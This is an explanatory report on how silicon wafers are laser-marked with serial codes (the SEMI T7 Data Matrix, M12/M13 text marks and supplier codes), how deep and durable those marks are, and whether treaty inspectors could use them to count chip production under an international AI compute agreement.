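# Laser Serial Marks on Silicon Wafers and Their Use in Verifying an AI Compute Treaty

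## Wafers, chip factories and the idea of counting wafers

Laser serial marks are small identification codes that suppliers cut into silicon wafers with a laser. A wafer is a thin disc of single-crystal silicon on which a factory, called a fab, makes computer chips. Wafers for advanced chips are 300 mm across and a little over three quarters of a millimetre thick. Fabs read the codes to link each wafer to its record in a database.

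A treaty that limited the computing power available for AI would need some way to check how many chips a country makes. Most wafers for advanced chips already carry a serial number, so inspectors could in principle use these numbers to count production wafer by wafer. Engineers have documented the marking standards and factory practice well, but hardly anyone has studied this use. Whether the numbers would be reliable enough depends on how suppliers issue them, how fabs treat them, and how a determined government could tamper with them.

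### From crystal to shipping box

A wafer starts as molten silicon. In the Czochralski process, the supplier melts very pure silicon in a quartz crucible, adds a little of another element, such as boron or phosphorus, to set the electrical properties, and dips a thin seed crystal into the melt. The supplier then rotates the seed while slowly raising it, and one large, heavy crystal grows beneath it. Another method, float zone growth, produces purer crystals, but Kiel University's *Silicon Crystal Growth and Wafer Production* describes even 150 mm crystals as difficult to make that way, so 300 mm wafers are made with the Czochralski process.

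Siltronic, a large wafer supplier, has published an outline of the next steps. The supplier grinds the crystal into a cylinder of the right diameter with a notch along its side, which leaves a small nick in the edge of every wafer to show its orientation. A web of fine wire saws the cylinder into hundreds of wafers in a single pass. The supplier rounds off the wafers' brittle edges and then marks each wafer with a laser. According to Siltronic, the mark usually contains the supplier's identity, some technical information and an individual wafer number.

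In Siltronic's sequence, the wafer is marked before lapping, a coarse levelling that takes roughly ten micrometres of silicon off each face, and before etching and polishing, so the mark has to survive all three steps. Marking this early helps with accounting because the wafer has a number from almost the moment it becomes a separate object. It also complicates the accounts, because if the supplier rejects a wafer after marking it, the supplier's books contain a number that no customer will ever receive.

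Suppliers polish both sides of a 300 mm wafer smooth, and the fab builds its circuits on the front surface. *Standard Terminology of Silicon Technology* defines the back surface as the exposed surface opposite the front. It discourages the word "backside", though many engineers use it. On 300 mm wafers, the supplier's serial number goes on the back, in a pattern of dots defined in *Specification for Back Surface Marking of Double-Side Polished Wafers*. This specification comes from SEMI, the industry association that publishes most wafer standards.

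Finished wafers travel in groups. A lot is a group of wafers, usually up to 25, that a factory processes together, and a carrier is the closed box that moves them. UniversityWafer's *Silicon Wafer Preparation for Device Research & Production*, a vendor's guide, says the supplier groups wafers directly after polishing. The wafers ship to the customer in a box that opens at the front. The Standards.ie catalogue lists one SEMI specification for this box and another for the whole 300 mm shipping system. Siltronic packs its wafers so that customers can put them straight into their production lines.

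### From wafer start to chip

A wafer start occurs when a fab takes a blank wafer out of stock and sends it into the production line. The fab then builds many copies of the same circuit on the wafer's front surface by depositing, patterning and etching one layer after another. Each copy occupies a small rectangle of silicon called a die. Before separating the dies, manufacturers commonly grind the wafer thinner from the back, which also removes any marks the supplier made there. They then cut the wafer apart, discard the faulty dies and package the good ones. A finished AI processor contains one or more of these dies and no longer has a visible wafer number.

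The industry also ordinarily measures a fab's size in wafer starts. In *The chip landscape*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development measures capacity as the maximum number of wafers a fab can process in a month. That figure does not depend on the kind of chip, the die size or the yield (the share of dies that work). The US Code of Federal Regulations uses similar units in its definition of *Semiconductor manufacturing capacity*, which measures wafer plants in wafers per year, fabs in wafer starts per year and packaging plants in packages per year.

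The supplier and the fab, often in different countries, keep separate records of the same wafers, which an inspector can compare. The number of wafers that suppliers have shipped to a fab should equal the number the fab has started processing, scrapped, returned or still has in stock. No such simple equality holds once each wafer has been cut into a few dozen or a few hundred dies, some of which are discarded.

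TechInsights' *300mm Fab Capacity to Surpass 10M Wafers per Month in 2025* projected that the world's fabs would be able to start more than 10 million 300 mm wafers a month in 2025, or 400,000 lots of 25. Only a small part of this silicon becomes AI processors. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) puts the number of highly advanced fabs that matter for AI computing in the dozens, while the OECD counts 1,326 fabs of all kinds in production.

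### Why a treaty would care about wafers

Developers train the largest AI models on large numbers of specialised chips, so chips are an obvious thing for a treaty to limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues for tracking chips along their supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because the chain is narrow. In the draft treaty text of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), monitoring of new chips starts at fabrication, so all later tracking depends on the factory's count of the chips it made.

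That figure could be false. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes three ways a state might produce AI chips in secret: a fab could declare its machines honestly but under-report its output, a declared fab could hide some of its machines, or the state could run a fab it never declared. All three consume blank wafers. Baker's proposed checks include monitoring what fabs buy, and Barnett and colleagues list silicon wafers among the materials a treaty might control.

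How much silicon would a cheat need? Less than one might think. Take a processor with a single die of 800 square millimetres. A common estimate for the number of whole dies on a wafer is

N ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the diameter of the wafer and S the area of the die. The first term divides the area of the disc by the area of a die, and the second takes off the incomplete rectangles around the edge. With d = 300 mm and S = 800 mm² the terms come to about 88 and 24, which leaves 64 dies. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium amount of computing power, several of which might be linked for one large training run. At 64 dies to the wafer, 5,000 chips come out of 79 wafers. If half the dies are faulty, they come out of 157, which is between six and seven lots. For a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month, that is about 0.3% of one month's work. The die size,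 the yield and the size of the fab are assumptions for the sake of illustration, but no plausible change to them would turn this into a conspicuous quantity of silicon.

Outside estimates cannot reveal a discrepancy of that size. Commercial data on fab capacity are largely informed guesses, so the OECD declines to put confidence intervals on them. It also thinks they probably understate capacity in China, where reporting is late and limited. Capacity is also only the maximum number of wafers a fab could start, so a fab that could start 50,000 and declares 45,000 may have had a slow month.

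Counting wafers sets a ceiling on the number of chips a fab can make, whatever its yield, because a wafer cannot produce more dies than fit on it. A treaty would surely count finished chips as well, but a fab can hide chips by understating its yield. If it reports that half of its dies failed when only a third did, a sixth of its dies are good chips that it can hide, and an inspector would need close access to the test results to prove the report false.

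Such a count has a serious limit. Even a perfect one would show only how much silicon went through the fab, and inspectors would still have to establish what the fab printed on it. A fab can turn much the same blank wafer into processors for a data centre or chips for a telephone. The draft treaty text just mentioned leaves its definitions of AI chips and its monitoring methods to an annex, because a chip's appearance is a poor guide to what it can do.

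### How many wafers, or which wafers

An account of wafers can record only how many there are, or it can list each one by serial number. Suppose, by analogy, that a bank counts the notes in a drawer every evening and always finds a thousand. If a clerk takes ten notes in the morning and puts back ten others before closing time, the count will not reveal the swap. If the bank instead checks the notes against a list of the original thousand serial numbers, it will find that ten are missing and that ten others are not on the list.

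Bulk counting establishes only how many wafers a fab has, while item accounting also identifies each one. Suppose a fab receives 1,000 wafers and declares that it has started 900, scrapped 60 and kept 40 in stock. An inspector counts 40 wafers on the shelf and 60 in the scrap bin, which matches the declaration. But the fab may have used the 60 "scrapped" wafers to make undeclared chips and filled the bin with 60 old wafers from somewhere else. A bulk count would miss the substitution. Under item accounting, the inspector compares the serial numbers on the wafers in the bin with those the supplier shipped, so the fab would have to put false marks on all 60 substitutes to avoid detection. The same comparison would reveal wafers borrowed from a neighbouring plant for the day of the inspection.

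Nuclear inspectors have worked with this distinction for decades. In its safeguards glossary, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022) classes nuclear material as being in item form when it consists of individually identifiable units, such as fuel assemblies. Liquids, gases and powders are in bulk form. So are large numbers of fuel pellets that are not individually identified, even though they are solid and can be counted. By analogy, wafers that an inspector counts without reading their serial numbers are in bulk form, and reading the numbers would put them in item form.

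The analogy fits a fab poorly. The IAEA uses the term "item facility" only where items stay unaltered while they are there, as fuel does in a storage installation. A supplier's warehouse or a sealed shipping box would meet that condition. A fab does not, because it alters the wafers, which are cut up at the end of the process.

In his history of nuclear safeguards, Baker found no case in which a state diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under comprehensive safeguards. The system's early failures involved sites that states had never declared, which accounts kept at declared sites could not have revealed on their own. This record gives some reason to take item accounting inside a declared fab seriously, but much less reason to hope that it would be enough.

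### Honest fabs and cheating states

How useful wafer serial numbers are to a treaty depends on two questions. The first is whether a number reliably identifies a wafer when everyone is honest. Even then, two wafers can have the same number, a layer of film can make a mark illegible, a mark can be misread, or a wafer can be in the wrong slot of its carrier. The second question is whether the number still identifies the wafer when a state wants to cheat and can use the fab's engineers and machines to do it.

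The marks were designed for honest use. SEMI's *Specification for Serial Alphanumeric Marking of Silicon Wafers*, which first appeared in 1988, gives the code's purpose as linking each wafer to its stored properties for "tracking and control during wafer and device manufacture". A fab that uses the code this way wants it to be right, because it loses money if it mixes up its wafers and gains nothing by deceiving itself about which is which.

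A treaty reverses those incentives, and even within the industry some engineers hold that records alone do not prove an object is genuine. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) reports a talk by Prabhu Jayanna of the chip company AMD, whose worries include counterfeiters. He wants every step from raw wafer to final device recorded, but he also asks for cryptographic guarantees, such as digital signatures, and third-party review. Scher and Thiergart consider a well-resourced state as the opponent, which might control the fab, the fab's wafer database, and possibly the wafer supplier.

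## What the mark contains and who issues the number

The supplier's mark on a 300 mm wafer is a small rectangle of dots, sometimes with a line of ordinary letters and digits beside it. The dots encode twelve characters. Eight identify the wafer, two identify the supplier, and the last two are check characters, which help a machine detect errors in reading the others. Other details an inspector might want, such as when the supplier made the wafer or who bought it, are in company records.

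### The dot symbol

Engineers call the rectangle a T7 symbol, after the short name of SEMI's specification for these marks. It is a grid of 8 rows and 32 columns, and each position either has a dot or is blank. According to Barcodesoft's *SEMI T7 Data Matrix Back Surface Marking*, a page from a vendor of marking software, the whole symbol measures 1 mm by 4 mm, so neighbouring positions are about an eighth of a millimetre apart. T7 does not specify how to make the dots, but SEMI assumes that suppliers will cut them one at a time with a laser.

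SEMI kept the symbol small so that it would intrude as little as possible on the "fixed quality area", which covers most of the wafer. Buyers hold suppliers to strict limits on flatness and other properties within this area. In 2015 SEMI extended T7 to 450 mm wafers, a size then under development, according to Solid State Technology's *Notchless wafer standard approved*.

The pattern is a form of Data Matrix, a two-dimensional code also used on medicine packets and circuit boards. T7 takes its format and algorithms from ISO/IEC 16022, the international standard that defines Data Matrix. GS1 (2018), the organisation behind most retail bar codes, explains the layout in a guideline. Two adjoining sides of the rectangle form a solid L, which a reading device uses to find the symbol's size and orientation. Dots alternate with blanks along the other two sides, so the device can count the rows and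 columns. An empty margin at least one dot position wide surrounds the symbol. Either dark or light elements can represent a one (GS1, 2022), which is useful on silicon because a laser dot may look brighter or darker than the surface around it, depending on the lighting.

An 8-by-32 Data Matrix has two halves, each with its own border. The borders take up 88 of the 256 positions and leave 168 for the encoded information. These form 21 groups of eight, called codewords.

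According to *QR Code*, a technical guide to two-dimensional codes, an 8 by 32 Data Matrix can hold 20 digits, or 13 characters if they include letters. Data Matrix can fit two digits into one codeword, so 20 digits fill ten of the mark's 21 codewords. The other eleven are for error correction.

The twelve characters of a wafer mark therefore fit, with room for one more, but only if the software uses a compact encoding. At one codeword per character, a mark made up mostly of letters would need more than the ten codewords available. The current edition of the Data Matrix standard, from ISO (2024), includes several compact encodings, including C40, which stores three capital letters or digits in two codewords.

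### How much damage it tolerates

Data Matrix corrects errors with Reed-Solomon coding. The marking software calculates eleven extra codewords from the ten that contain data, and the laser cuts all 21. If some are damaged, the reader can use the mathematical relation between the codewords to work out which are wrong and what they should have been. Correcting each wrong codeword takes two of the extra ones, roughly speaking one to find the error and one to repair it, so eleven extra codewords can correct up to five wrong ones.

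Five out of 21 is 24%, which agrees with the "about a quarter" that TEC-IT's *Data Matrix (ECC200)* gives for the code in general. The size of the symbol fixes the amount of error correction, so a supplier cannot choose a stronger setting.

The quarter refers to codewords, so where the damaged dots are matters more than how many there are. The reader can recover all 40 positions if a speck of dirt covers exactly five codewords, but it fails if six dots are wrong and each belongs to a different codeword. Data Matrix keeps the eight positions of a codeword close together, so a small blemish or a thin scratch across the short side of the symbol usually spoils only a few codewords. A scratch along the symbol's whole length would pass through at least nine, which is probably too many. Error correction also doesn't cover the border, and damage there can prevent the reader from finding the symbol.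 How often a real mark suffers this kind of damage depends on the depth of the dots and on what the fab does to the back of the wafer.

For accounting, it matters a good deal whether a damaged symbol gives no reading or a wrong one. Somebody can investigate a missing reading, while a wrong number goes into the records unnoticed. Here the T7 symbol does very well. Suppose damage has scrambled the codewords at random. The chance that the result happens to lie within five codewords of some other valid symbol is about

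C(21,5) × 255⁵ / 256¹¹ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹¹

where C(21,5) is the number of ways to choose five codewords out of 21. That is less than one in ten billion. Real damage is not quite random, and this estimate assumes that T7 uses the ordinary error correction for a symbol of its size. Even so, an inspector who scans T7 symbols should expect some unreadable wafers and hardly any misread ones.

### The line of text beside it

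Some 300 mm wafers also have a line of text on the back. ManualsOnline's *SEMI Wafer Marking Specifications*, an appendix from an older wafer reader's manual, describes this line as an optional string of twelve characters. The line's format comes from another SEMI specification, M12, which covers serial numbers in ordinary letters and digits.

The text is about four times as long as the symbol. In Barcodesoft's *SEMI OCR Font & SEMI M12/M13 Standardization*, the characters are about 1.6 mm high and 1.4 mm apart, so twelve of them take up about 16 mm. An inspector can read them by eye, without having to trust anyone's scanner. But the text has no error correction, so an illegible character cannot be recovered from the rest of the line. The line is also optional, so treaty inspectors could not count on finding it.

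### Decoding the twelve characters

Barcodesoft's page on T7 includes a sample input for its software, 12345678AS. The full mark for such a wafer would break down as follows.

| Position | In the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 12345678 | The supplier's own number for the wafer |
| 9 and 10 | AS | The supplier code, in this case for American Silicon Products |
| 11 | A letter from A to H | First check character |
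| 12 | A digit from 0 to 7 | Second check character |

The user types the first ten characters and the software adds the last two. ManualsOnline's *In-Sight 1700 Series Wafer Reader*, another part of the same manual, gives the permitted values for those two. If the reader finds a K in the eleventh position, it can reject the reading immediately, because no valid mark has a K there. If it finds a permitted pair, such as B3, it recalculates the pair from the first ten characters and compares the results.

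Only 64 pairs of check characters are permitted, so on average at least 1 in 64 randomly garbled numbers will pass the check. A failed check also doesn't show which character is wrong, so the reader has to try again. The check is much weaker than the error correction in the dot symbol, and it adds very little protection to a T7 symbol. It matters more for the line of text, which has no other protection.

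Barcodesoft attributes the check rule to M13, a specification for longer text marks, on its main T7 page, but to M12 on an older page. M12 is the more likely source, because its calculation runs over ten characters, as T7 requires, while M13's runs over sixteen. SEMI also lists M12, but not M13, among the specifications that T7 refers to.

In either case, the rule for computing the check characters is public, and vendors sell software that applies it. Anyone can produce correct check characters for any number, so they are not evidence of who cut the mark.

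### Enough numbers, but no clear rule against reuse

If a supplier uses all 26 letters and all 10 digits, the eight characters give

36⁸ = 2,821,109,907,456

or about 2.8 trillion numbers for each supplier code. Nobody is going to run out. SEMI (2026) put worldwide shipments of silicon wafers in 2025 at 12,973 million square inches, a figure that covers wafers of every diameter. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 110 square inches. If all the silicon had gone into 300 mm wafers, there would have been about 118 million of them, and the true number must be smaller. At 118 million a year, a single supplier code would last for nearly 24,000 years.

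Industry growth barely affects this. In July, SEMI (2026) reported shipments of 3,573 million square inches for the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, a full year's shipments would be at most 130 million wafers.

A supplier can still use up its numbers much faster by restricting how it forms them. If it uses only digits, it has 100 million numbers, and a plant that makes ten million wafers a year would have to start reusing them after ten years. A supplier might also reserve some characters to identify the crystal or the production date, which would leave fewer for counting wafers.

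Having plenty of possible numbers also helps an inspector detect invented ones. Suppose a supplier has issued 100 million numbers under one code and scattered them evenly over the whole range. Somebody who invents an eight-character number then has about one chance in 28,000 of hitting one that exists, so checking against the supplier's list would expose nearly every invented number. This advantage disappears if the supplier issues numbers in sequence, because anyone who has seen a few real wafers can guess the numbers of others.

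SEMI's public summaries of T7, M12 and M13 contain no rule against using a number twice, though the full specifications, which SEMI sells, may contain one. M12's stated purpose is to link each wafer to its record. If two wafers in the same database shared a number, it would be unclear which record belonged to which wafer, so suppliers have good reason to avoid duplicates among wafers still in use. They have much less reason to avoid reusing the number of a wafer that a customer cut into chips fifteen years ago.

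A treaty would need the stronger rule, which bans reuse entirely. If suppliers could reuse a number after some years, a fab could explain a suspicious duplicate by claiming that one of the wafers was old stock found in a storeroom. Because numbers are so plentiful, a ban would cost suppliers little beyond software changes, and the drafters would do well to write it into the treaty whatever the specifications require.

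### Older marks, and a merger that did not happen

T7 is the youngest of four SEMI specifications that suppliers have used for wafer identification. The others cover text and bar codes.

| Specification | Form of the mark | Contents | Wafer diameter | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T7 | Dot symbol on the back | 12 characters: wafer number, supplier, check characters | 300 and 450 mm | 2016, reapproved 2022 |
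| M12 | Line of text | The same 12 characters | 100 to 200 mm, optional on 300 mm | 2023 |
| M13 | Line of text | 18 characters, including some properties of the silicon | 100 to 200 mm | 2023 |
| T1 | Bar code on the back | Letters and digits with one check character | 125 mm and larger | 1995 |

SEMI includes the date of each edition in its name, so T7-0516 is the May 2016 edition. The diameters for the text marks and the bar code come from the old reader manual and reflect practice around 2000.

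M13 is the most useful mark to an inspector. According to SEMI, its code covers the wafer's number and origin, its approximate resistivity (how strongly the silicon resists an electric current), the element that the supplier added to the crystal, and the direction in which the crystal grew. A laboratory can measure several of these properties. If the measured resistivity were very different from the one in the mark, the inspector would know that something was wrong without asking the supplier for anything. A T7 mark does not allow this test by itself, because the inspector would have to get the wafer's specifications from the supplier's database and trust that they were correct.

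The bar code, BC412, is the oldest machine-readable mark in the table. According to Seagull Scientific's *BC412*, IBM and Computer Identics developed it in 1988, and SEMI adopted it in 1992. Its name comes from the four bars in twelve possible positions that make up each character. The bars are all the same width because thick and thin bars are hard to tell apart on a surface with as little contrast as silicon. Boxshot's *BC412 Barcode* adds that the code leaves out the letter O, which is easy to confuse with zero, and puts its check character second instead of last.

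A BC412 code is 13 to 29 mm wide, including margins, according to Barcodesoft's *BC-412 Code Software*, while the T7 symbol fits twelve characters and its error correction into 4 mm. SEMI no longer lists T1 among the specifications it sells, which suggests that it has withdrawn the standard. It does list T14, a specification for a "Micro ID" on 300 mm wafers, so T7 is not the only marking scheme SEMI has defined for that size.

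M12 and M13 overlap so much that SEMI once planned to combine them. In September 2020 Nguyen wrote in *Major Revision to Specification for Alphanumeric Marking of Silicon Wafers* that the two were nearly identical apart from the number of characters, and that suppliers and users did not understand why both existed. Under a plan led by Emily Liew of the chipmaker X-FAB, a task force would move all of M12 into M13, put the result to a vote and then withdraw M12. Other specifications that cited M12, possibly including T7, would have needed new references.

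SEMI did not carry this out. It issued new editions of both specifications in May 2023 and still sells them separately. The new M12 does address the confusion Nguyen described. In its summary, SEMI now states that M12 leaves crystal properties to M13, and refers to M13 by a longer title ending "with Crystal Properties". M12 thus specifies a plain serial number, and M13 specifies a serial number with a description of the silicon. This is slightly convenient for a treaty, because the twelve-character number that T7 shares with M12 still has its own specification.

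### The list of supplier codes

Each supplier numbers its own wafers, and SEMI only keeps the list of two-letter supplier codes. The June 2026 edition of SEMI's *List of Wafer Supplier Identification Codes* contains about 245 of the 676 possible codes.

Many codes refer to a single plant or subsidiary. The German supplier Siltronic has seven, among them WA for its plant in Burghausen, WF for Freiberg and three for companies in Singapore. The Japanese supplier Shin-Etsu Handotai (SEH) has eleven. With codes this specific, an inspector could check a wafer against one factory's output, which is much easier than checking it against a multinational company's total production.

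The letters can be misleading. UK is the code for SEH Malaysia, while SEH's Scottish plant has LS. CN stands for one Chinese company, SICC, rather than for China. Among other Chinese companies, Zing Semiconductor has ZS, Xi'an ESWIN has EW, and two Zhonghuan companies have LX and GC. A treaty would need the cooperation of Chinese wafer suppliers as well as Japanese, German, Taiwanese and Korean ones, and the naming system already includes Chinese companies.

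Some companies on the list do not grow crystals. Anhui Changjiang Reclaim (code FR) reclaims used wafers by stripping and repolishing them. Intel (TD), IBM and Texas Instruments also have codes, as does LPKF (VI), which makes laser equipment. The list does not give reasons for these entries. The reasons may be harmless, since a chipmaker might have made its own wafers in the past or might want to mark special ones. But because a company that runs fabs can have a code, a correctly formed mark with a registered code does not prove that the wafer came straight from an independent supplier.

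SEMI also warns that some companies on the list no longer exist, and it marks two Komatsu subsidiaries as obsolete without removing them. Keeping old codes makes sense, because wafers with those codes may still be in storerooms, and giving the letters to a new company would make the old marks ambiguous. A new wafer with a defunct company's code ought to make an inspector suspicious, but the list does not give the dates when each code was in use.

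Some supplier codes have stayed the same when a company changed its owner or name. WA belonged to Wacker-Siltronic before the company became Siltronic. TS appears twice in the table of suppliers, once for GlobalWafers in Taiwan and once for Sino-American Silicon Products, its former name. The Taisil branch of GlobalWafers has two codes, GA and GT, and a third, TM, is still listed under Taisil's name from when it belonged to SunEdison. If a new owner keeps the old code but restarts the numbering, two wafers could have the same twelve characters even though neither company has used a number twice.

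SEMI relies on each company to report changes to its own entry and disclaims any warranty that the list is suitable for a particular purpose. The list also has small errors, such as the code CM, for Cincinnati Milacron, which is in the table sorted by company but missing from the one sorted by code. None of this causes much trouble in a fab, which buys from a handful of suppliers and knows them well. A verifier would need a more accurate and complete register, with a confirmed owner, a physical address and dates of use for every code. With 245 entries, many of them defunct, a small office could probably compile one in a few months.

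### What the mark leaves out

A T7 mark has no digital signature, the cryptographic code that lets a computer confirm who issued a message, and it has no room for one. Common signature schemes produce 64 bytes. The symbol's ten data codewords hold ten bytes, and the mark's twelve characters use nearly all of them. A signature would have to be stored in a database or a much larger symbol, and even then somebody could copy it along with the number.

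The mark has no field for the customer or the destination either. A supplier that marks its wafers before polishing, as Siltronic does, cannot yet know which box each wafer will ship in. If an inspector finds a wafer in one fab and the supplier says it sold that wafer to another, only the supplier's shipping records can reveal the mismatch. The date of manufacture must also come from the supplier's records, unless the supplier chose to encode it in the eight characters.

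These specifications also don't legally require anyone to mark wafers. SEMI's standards are voluntary and bind a supplier only when a customer writes them into a contract. Wafer World, a wafer vendor, discusses on its website the risks of buying wafers without a laser mark, which suggests that the law doesn't require one. Large fabs want marked wafers because their machines depend on the marks, but a fab could order a few hundred unmarked wafers without breaking any SEMI rule. A treaty that relied on serial numbers would have to make the mark compulsory and require fabs to explain any unmarked wafers in their possession.

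## How the mark is cut and how long it stays readable

Each dot in a T7 symbol is a small pit that a laser cuts in the back of the wafer. The depth of the pits largely determines how long an inspector can read the mark. A typical supplier mark is probably about 50 micrometres deep, in a wafer about 775 micrometres thick. It should last through most or all of chip production, but it disappears when a manufacturer grinds the finished wafer thinner.

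### What a laser pulse does to silicon

Marking lasers typically emit infrared light with a wavelength of about one micrometre, which cold silicon absorbs only weakly. Scaroni and McKee (1997), in *A close look at laser marking of silicon wafers*, put the absorption depth in cold silicon at about 250 micrometres. Silicon absorbs this light more strongly as it warms, and at 300 °C the absorption depth is only 36 micrometres. The start of the pulse therefore warms the surface, and the warm surface absorbs most of the rest. If the laser delivers its energy quickly enough, the surface reaches silicon's melting point of 1,410 °C while the material a few micrometres down is still solid.

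A gentle pulse melts the silicon, which flows outwards and freezes, leaving a shallow pit with a raised ring around it. A stronger pulse also boils some of the silicon, and the expanding vapour throws out droplets that freeze around the pit as slag. The vapour then condenses into a very fine powder. Slag or powder can ruin a chip if it gets onto the part of the wafer that holds the circuits.

*Method of making reference surface markings on semiconductor wafers by laser beam* (Kuhn-Kuhnenfeld, Kramler and Gerber, 1985), a patent from Siltronic's predecessor Wacker, describes a method between these extremes. The beam covers an area 1.5 to 6.5 times as large as the intended dot, with its energy set low enough that only the centre melts and partly vaporises. In one trial, a beam 155 micrometres wide left dots about 75 micrometres across and 1.8 micrometres deep, with a rim about one micrometre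 high and no slag.

GSI Group's *Method and system for laser soft marking*, a later patent from a maker of marking equipment, requires the energy of the laser pulse to stay within about 10 microjoules of a target that is usually between 600 and 1,100 microjoules. Changing the energy is therefore a poor way to adjust the depth of the dot, so GSI Group changes the length of the pulse instead. Longer pulses leave deeper dots, and the depths range from about 1 to 6 micrometres.

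To cut a much deeper pit, the supplier fires the laser repeatedly at the same spot. In *Method of producing laser-marked silicon wafer and laser-marked silicon wafer* (2022), each shot deepens the pit by about 4 micrometres, and extra power makes it wider but no deeper. Fourteen shots cut a pit of about 56 micrometres. A T7 symbol has 256 positions, and if half of them have dots, the symbol takes about 1,800 shots. At 1,000 pulses a second, the rate Scaroni and McKee give for a machine of the 1990s, this would take less than two seconds. A treaty that made marking compulsory would therefore take up very little of suppliers' laser time.

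### Soft and hard marks

Engineers call the shallow, mostly melted marks soft and the deep, vaporised ones hard. *Wafer Laser Marking Capabilities*, a price-list description from the wafer-marking company SVM, puts the boundary at 5 micrometres, as does *Semiconductor Wafers Including Indications of Crystal Orientation* (Koo, Choi and colleagues, 2015). *Wafer marking*, a patent by Marx, Gerhard and Franke from the chipmaker Infineon, also gives 5 micrometres as the depth where hard marks begin. *High-Precision SiC and GaN Marking with the Explorer One*, from the laser maker MKS, and *Wafer Marking Studio*, from the vendor Barcodesoft, give different ranges for hard marks.

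| Source | Soft mark (micrometres) | Hard mark (micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 1 to 5 | 5 to 100 |
| Marx and colleagues | 0.5 to 1 | 5 to 100 |
| Koo and colleagues | 5 or less | More than 5 |
| Scaroni and McKee | 2.6 | 5 to 20 |
| MKS | 0.3 to 5 | 50 to 150 |
| Barcodesoft | Not given | 12 to 25 |

The figures for soft marks agree fairly well. Those for hard marks vary too much to be much use to an inspector, partly because they come from different periods and uses. For instance, Scaroni and McKee's figure of 5 to 20 micrometres is for marks from the early days of the technology, when fabs mainly wanted something durable that a person could read.

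Patents on wafer production are a better guide to modern supplier marks, because their examples use 300 mm crystals. The fourteen-shot method leaves a dot 58 micrometres deep on the finished wafer. *Method of Printing Laser Mark and Method of Producing Laser-Marked Silicon Wafer* (2022) starts with dots 55 micrometres deep. These examples suggest that a T7 mark is well into the hard range, though they are not a survey of what suppliers ship. The dots' width also fits the standard. The 58-micrometre-deep dot is 116 micrometres across, and neighbouring positions in a T7 symbol are about 125 micrometres apart, so adjacent dots of this size nearly touch.

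Shallower marks are readable on a clean wafer. Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Laser marking micro ID for wafer identification*, made dots between 0.3 and 3.8 micrometres deep on polished wafers, and a commercial reader achieved a 100% read rate with codes about the size of a T7 symbol. Marks are cut deeper so that they survive later processing by suppliers and fabs.

### Why suppliers mark before polishing

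Suppliers cut the mark at slightly different stages. Siltronic cuts it before lapping, a coarse levelling step. *Silicon Wafer with Laser Mark and Manufacturing Method of the Same* (2026), a patent application, places the marking just after lapping. In both sequences, etching and polishing come afterwards.

Etching liquid dissolves silicon at the bottom of a pit as well as on the surface around it, so the pit gets wider without losing much depth. A polishing pad cannot reach the bottom, so every micrometre it removes from the surface makes the pit a micrometre shallower. In an example from Koo and colleagues, polishing reduces a pit's depth from 45 to 35 micrometres. Lapping should have the same effect, so a supplier who marks before lapping has to cut deeper to end up with the same mark.

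A mark cut before polishing has to be a hard one. In the fourteen-shot patent, polishing removes 5 micrometres from each side of the wafer, which would erase a soft mark with dots 2.6 micrometres deep.

Hard marking leaves raised material around the dots and damages the crystal. Another reason to do it early is that etching, which comes later, removes the raised material and repairs much of the damage. Christ and Maurantonio (1983), in *Influence of Laser Marking on Silicon Wafer Properties*, demonstrated this by oxidising marked wafers, a routine step in making chips. Near the marks on unetched wafers, the crystal developed dislocations and slip, which are faults where its layers of atoms have shifted. Wafers etched in an acid or caustic bath after marking developed neither. The finished wafers looked clean, but after applying and stripping off a light-sensitive coating, Christ and Maurantonio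 saw some particles under very high magnification.

Fabs often add their own marks after the supplier has finished polishing. Scaroni and McKee report that fabs prefer to wait until a wafer has been through a few steps, because marking usually commits it to one chip design or customer. Debris is much more dangerous at that stage, so a soft mark makes sense. A wafer can therefore have a hard supplier mark on the back and a soft fab mark on the front. An inspector needs to tell the two apart, because the fab chooses the number in its own mark.

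### What a deeper mark costs

Deep pits cause several problems, so suppliers don't cut every mark as deep as possible. The first problem arises during polishing. The polishing fluid contains fine abrasive grains. According to the fourteen-shot patent, some of these fall into the pits, leaving too few to wear down the rims, which end up slightly higher than the rest of the surface. The patent's remedy is to cut the top of each pit with a wider beam, so that etching gives it a sloping wall that holds more grains near the surface. The inventor admits that the mechanism is not entirely clear. The target in the 2026 application is a rim less than 25 nanometres high, and buyers of advanced wafers care about flatness on that scale.

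The laser's heat also strains the crystal around each dot, which makes the edge of the wafer less flat after polishing. The patent application *Method of Printing Laser Mark and Method of Producing Laser-Marked Silicon Wafer* compares infrared, green and ultraviolet lasers. When the supplier etched 50 micrometres off each side, the strain disappeared for all three lasers. When it etched off 12.5 micrometres or less, strain remained around many of the infrared and green dots but none of the ultraviolet ones. Since suppliers normally etch away only a few micrometres, the application recommends using an ultraviolet laser rather than a longer, more expensive etch.

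Films can also peel off around the dots. The 2026 application describes three wafers with dots 88 to 100 micrometres deep, each coated with one micrometre of nitride and heated to 1,000 °C. The film peeled around the dots that etching had made nearly square, but held around the two rounder kinds. Three wafers are too few to establish a precise limit, but they suggest that the shape of a deep dot affects whether the film peels.

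Koo and colleagues add that deep pits trap particles during later processing and make a wafer more likely to break under the pressure of polishing. Iwase and Nadahara (2006), in the Toshiba patent *Semiconductor wafer and a method for manufacturing a semiconductor wafer*, are more worried about lithography, the step in which a machine projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer. The machine holds the wafer by its back, so a bump there can push part of the front out of focus.

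The mark is near the edge, where a slightly raised rim or a loose flake does the least harm, because fabs don't expect good chips from the outermost strip of the wafer. Barcodesoft places the T7 symbol just outside the fixed quality area, five degrees around from the line through the notch. Deeper marks would last longer, but a treaty that required them would give fabs reason to object to the extra breakage and particles.

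### Wear inside the fab

Making a chip can take several hundred steps, many of which add material to the wafer or remove it. *Laser marking method for semiconductor wafer*, another patent, describes how the dots become harder to read as production goes on, because each new film covers them and each removal step scrapes them.

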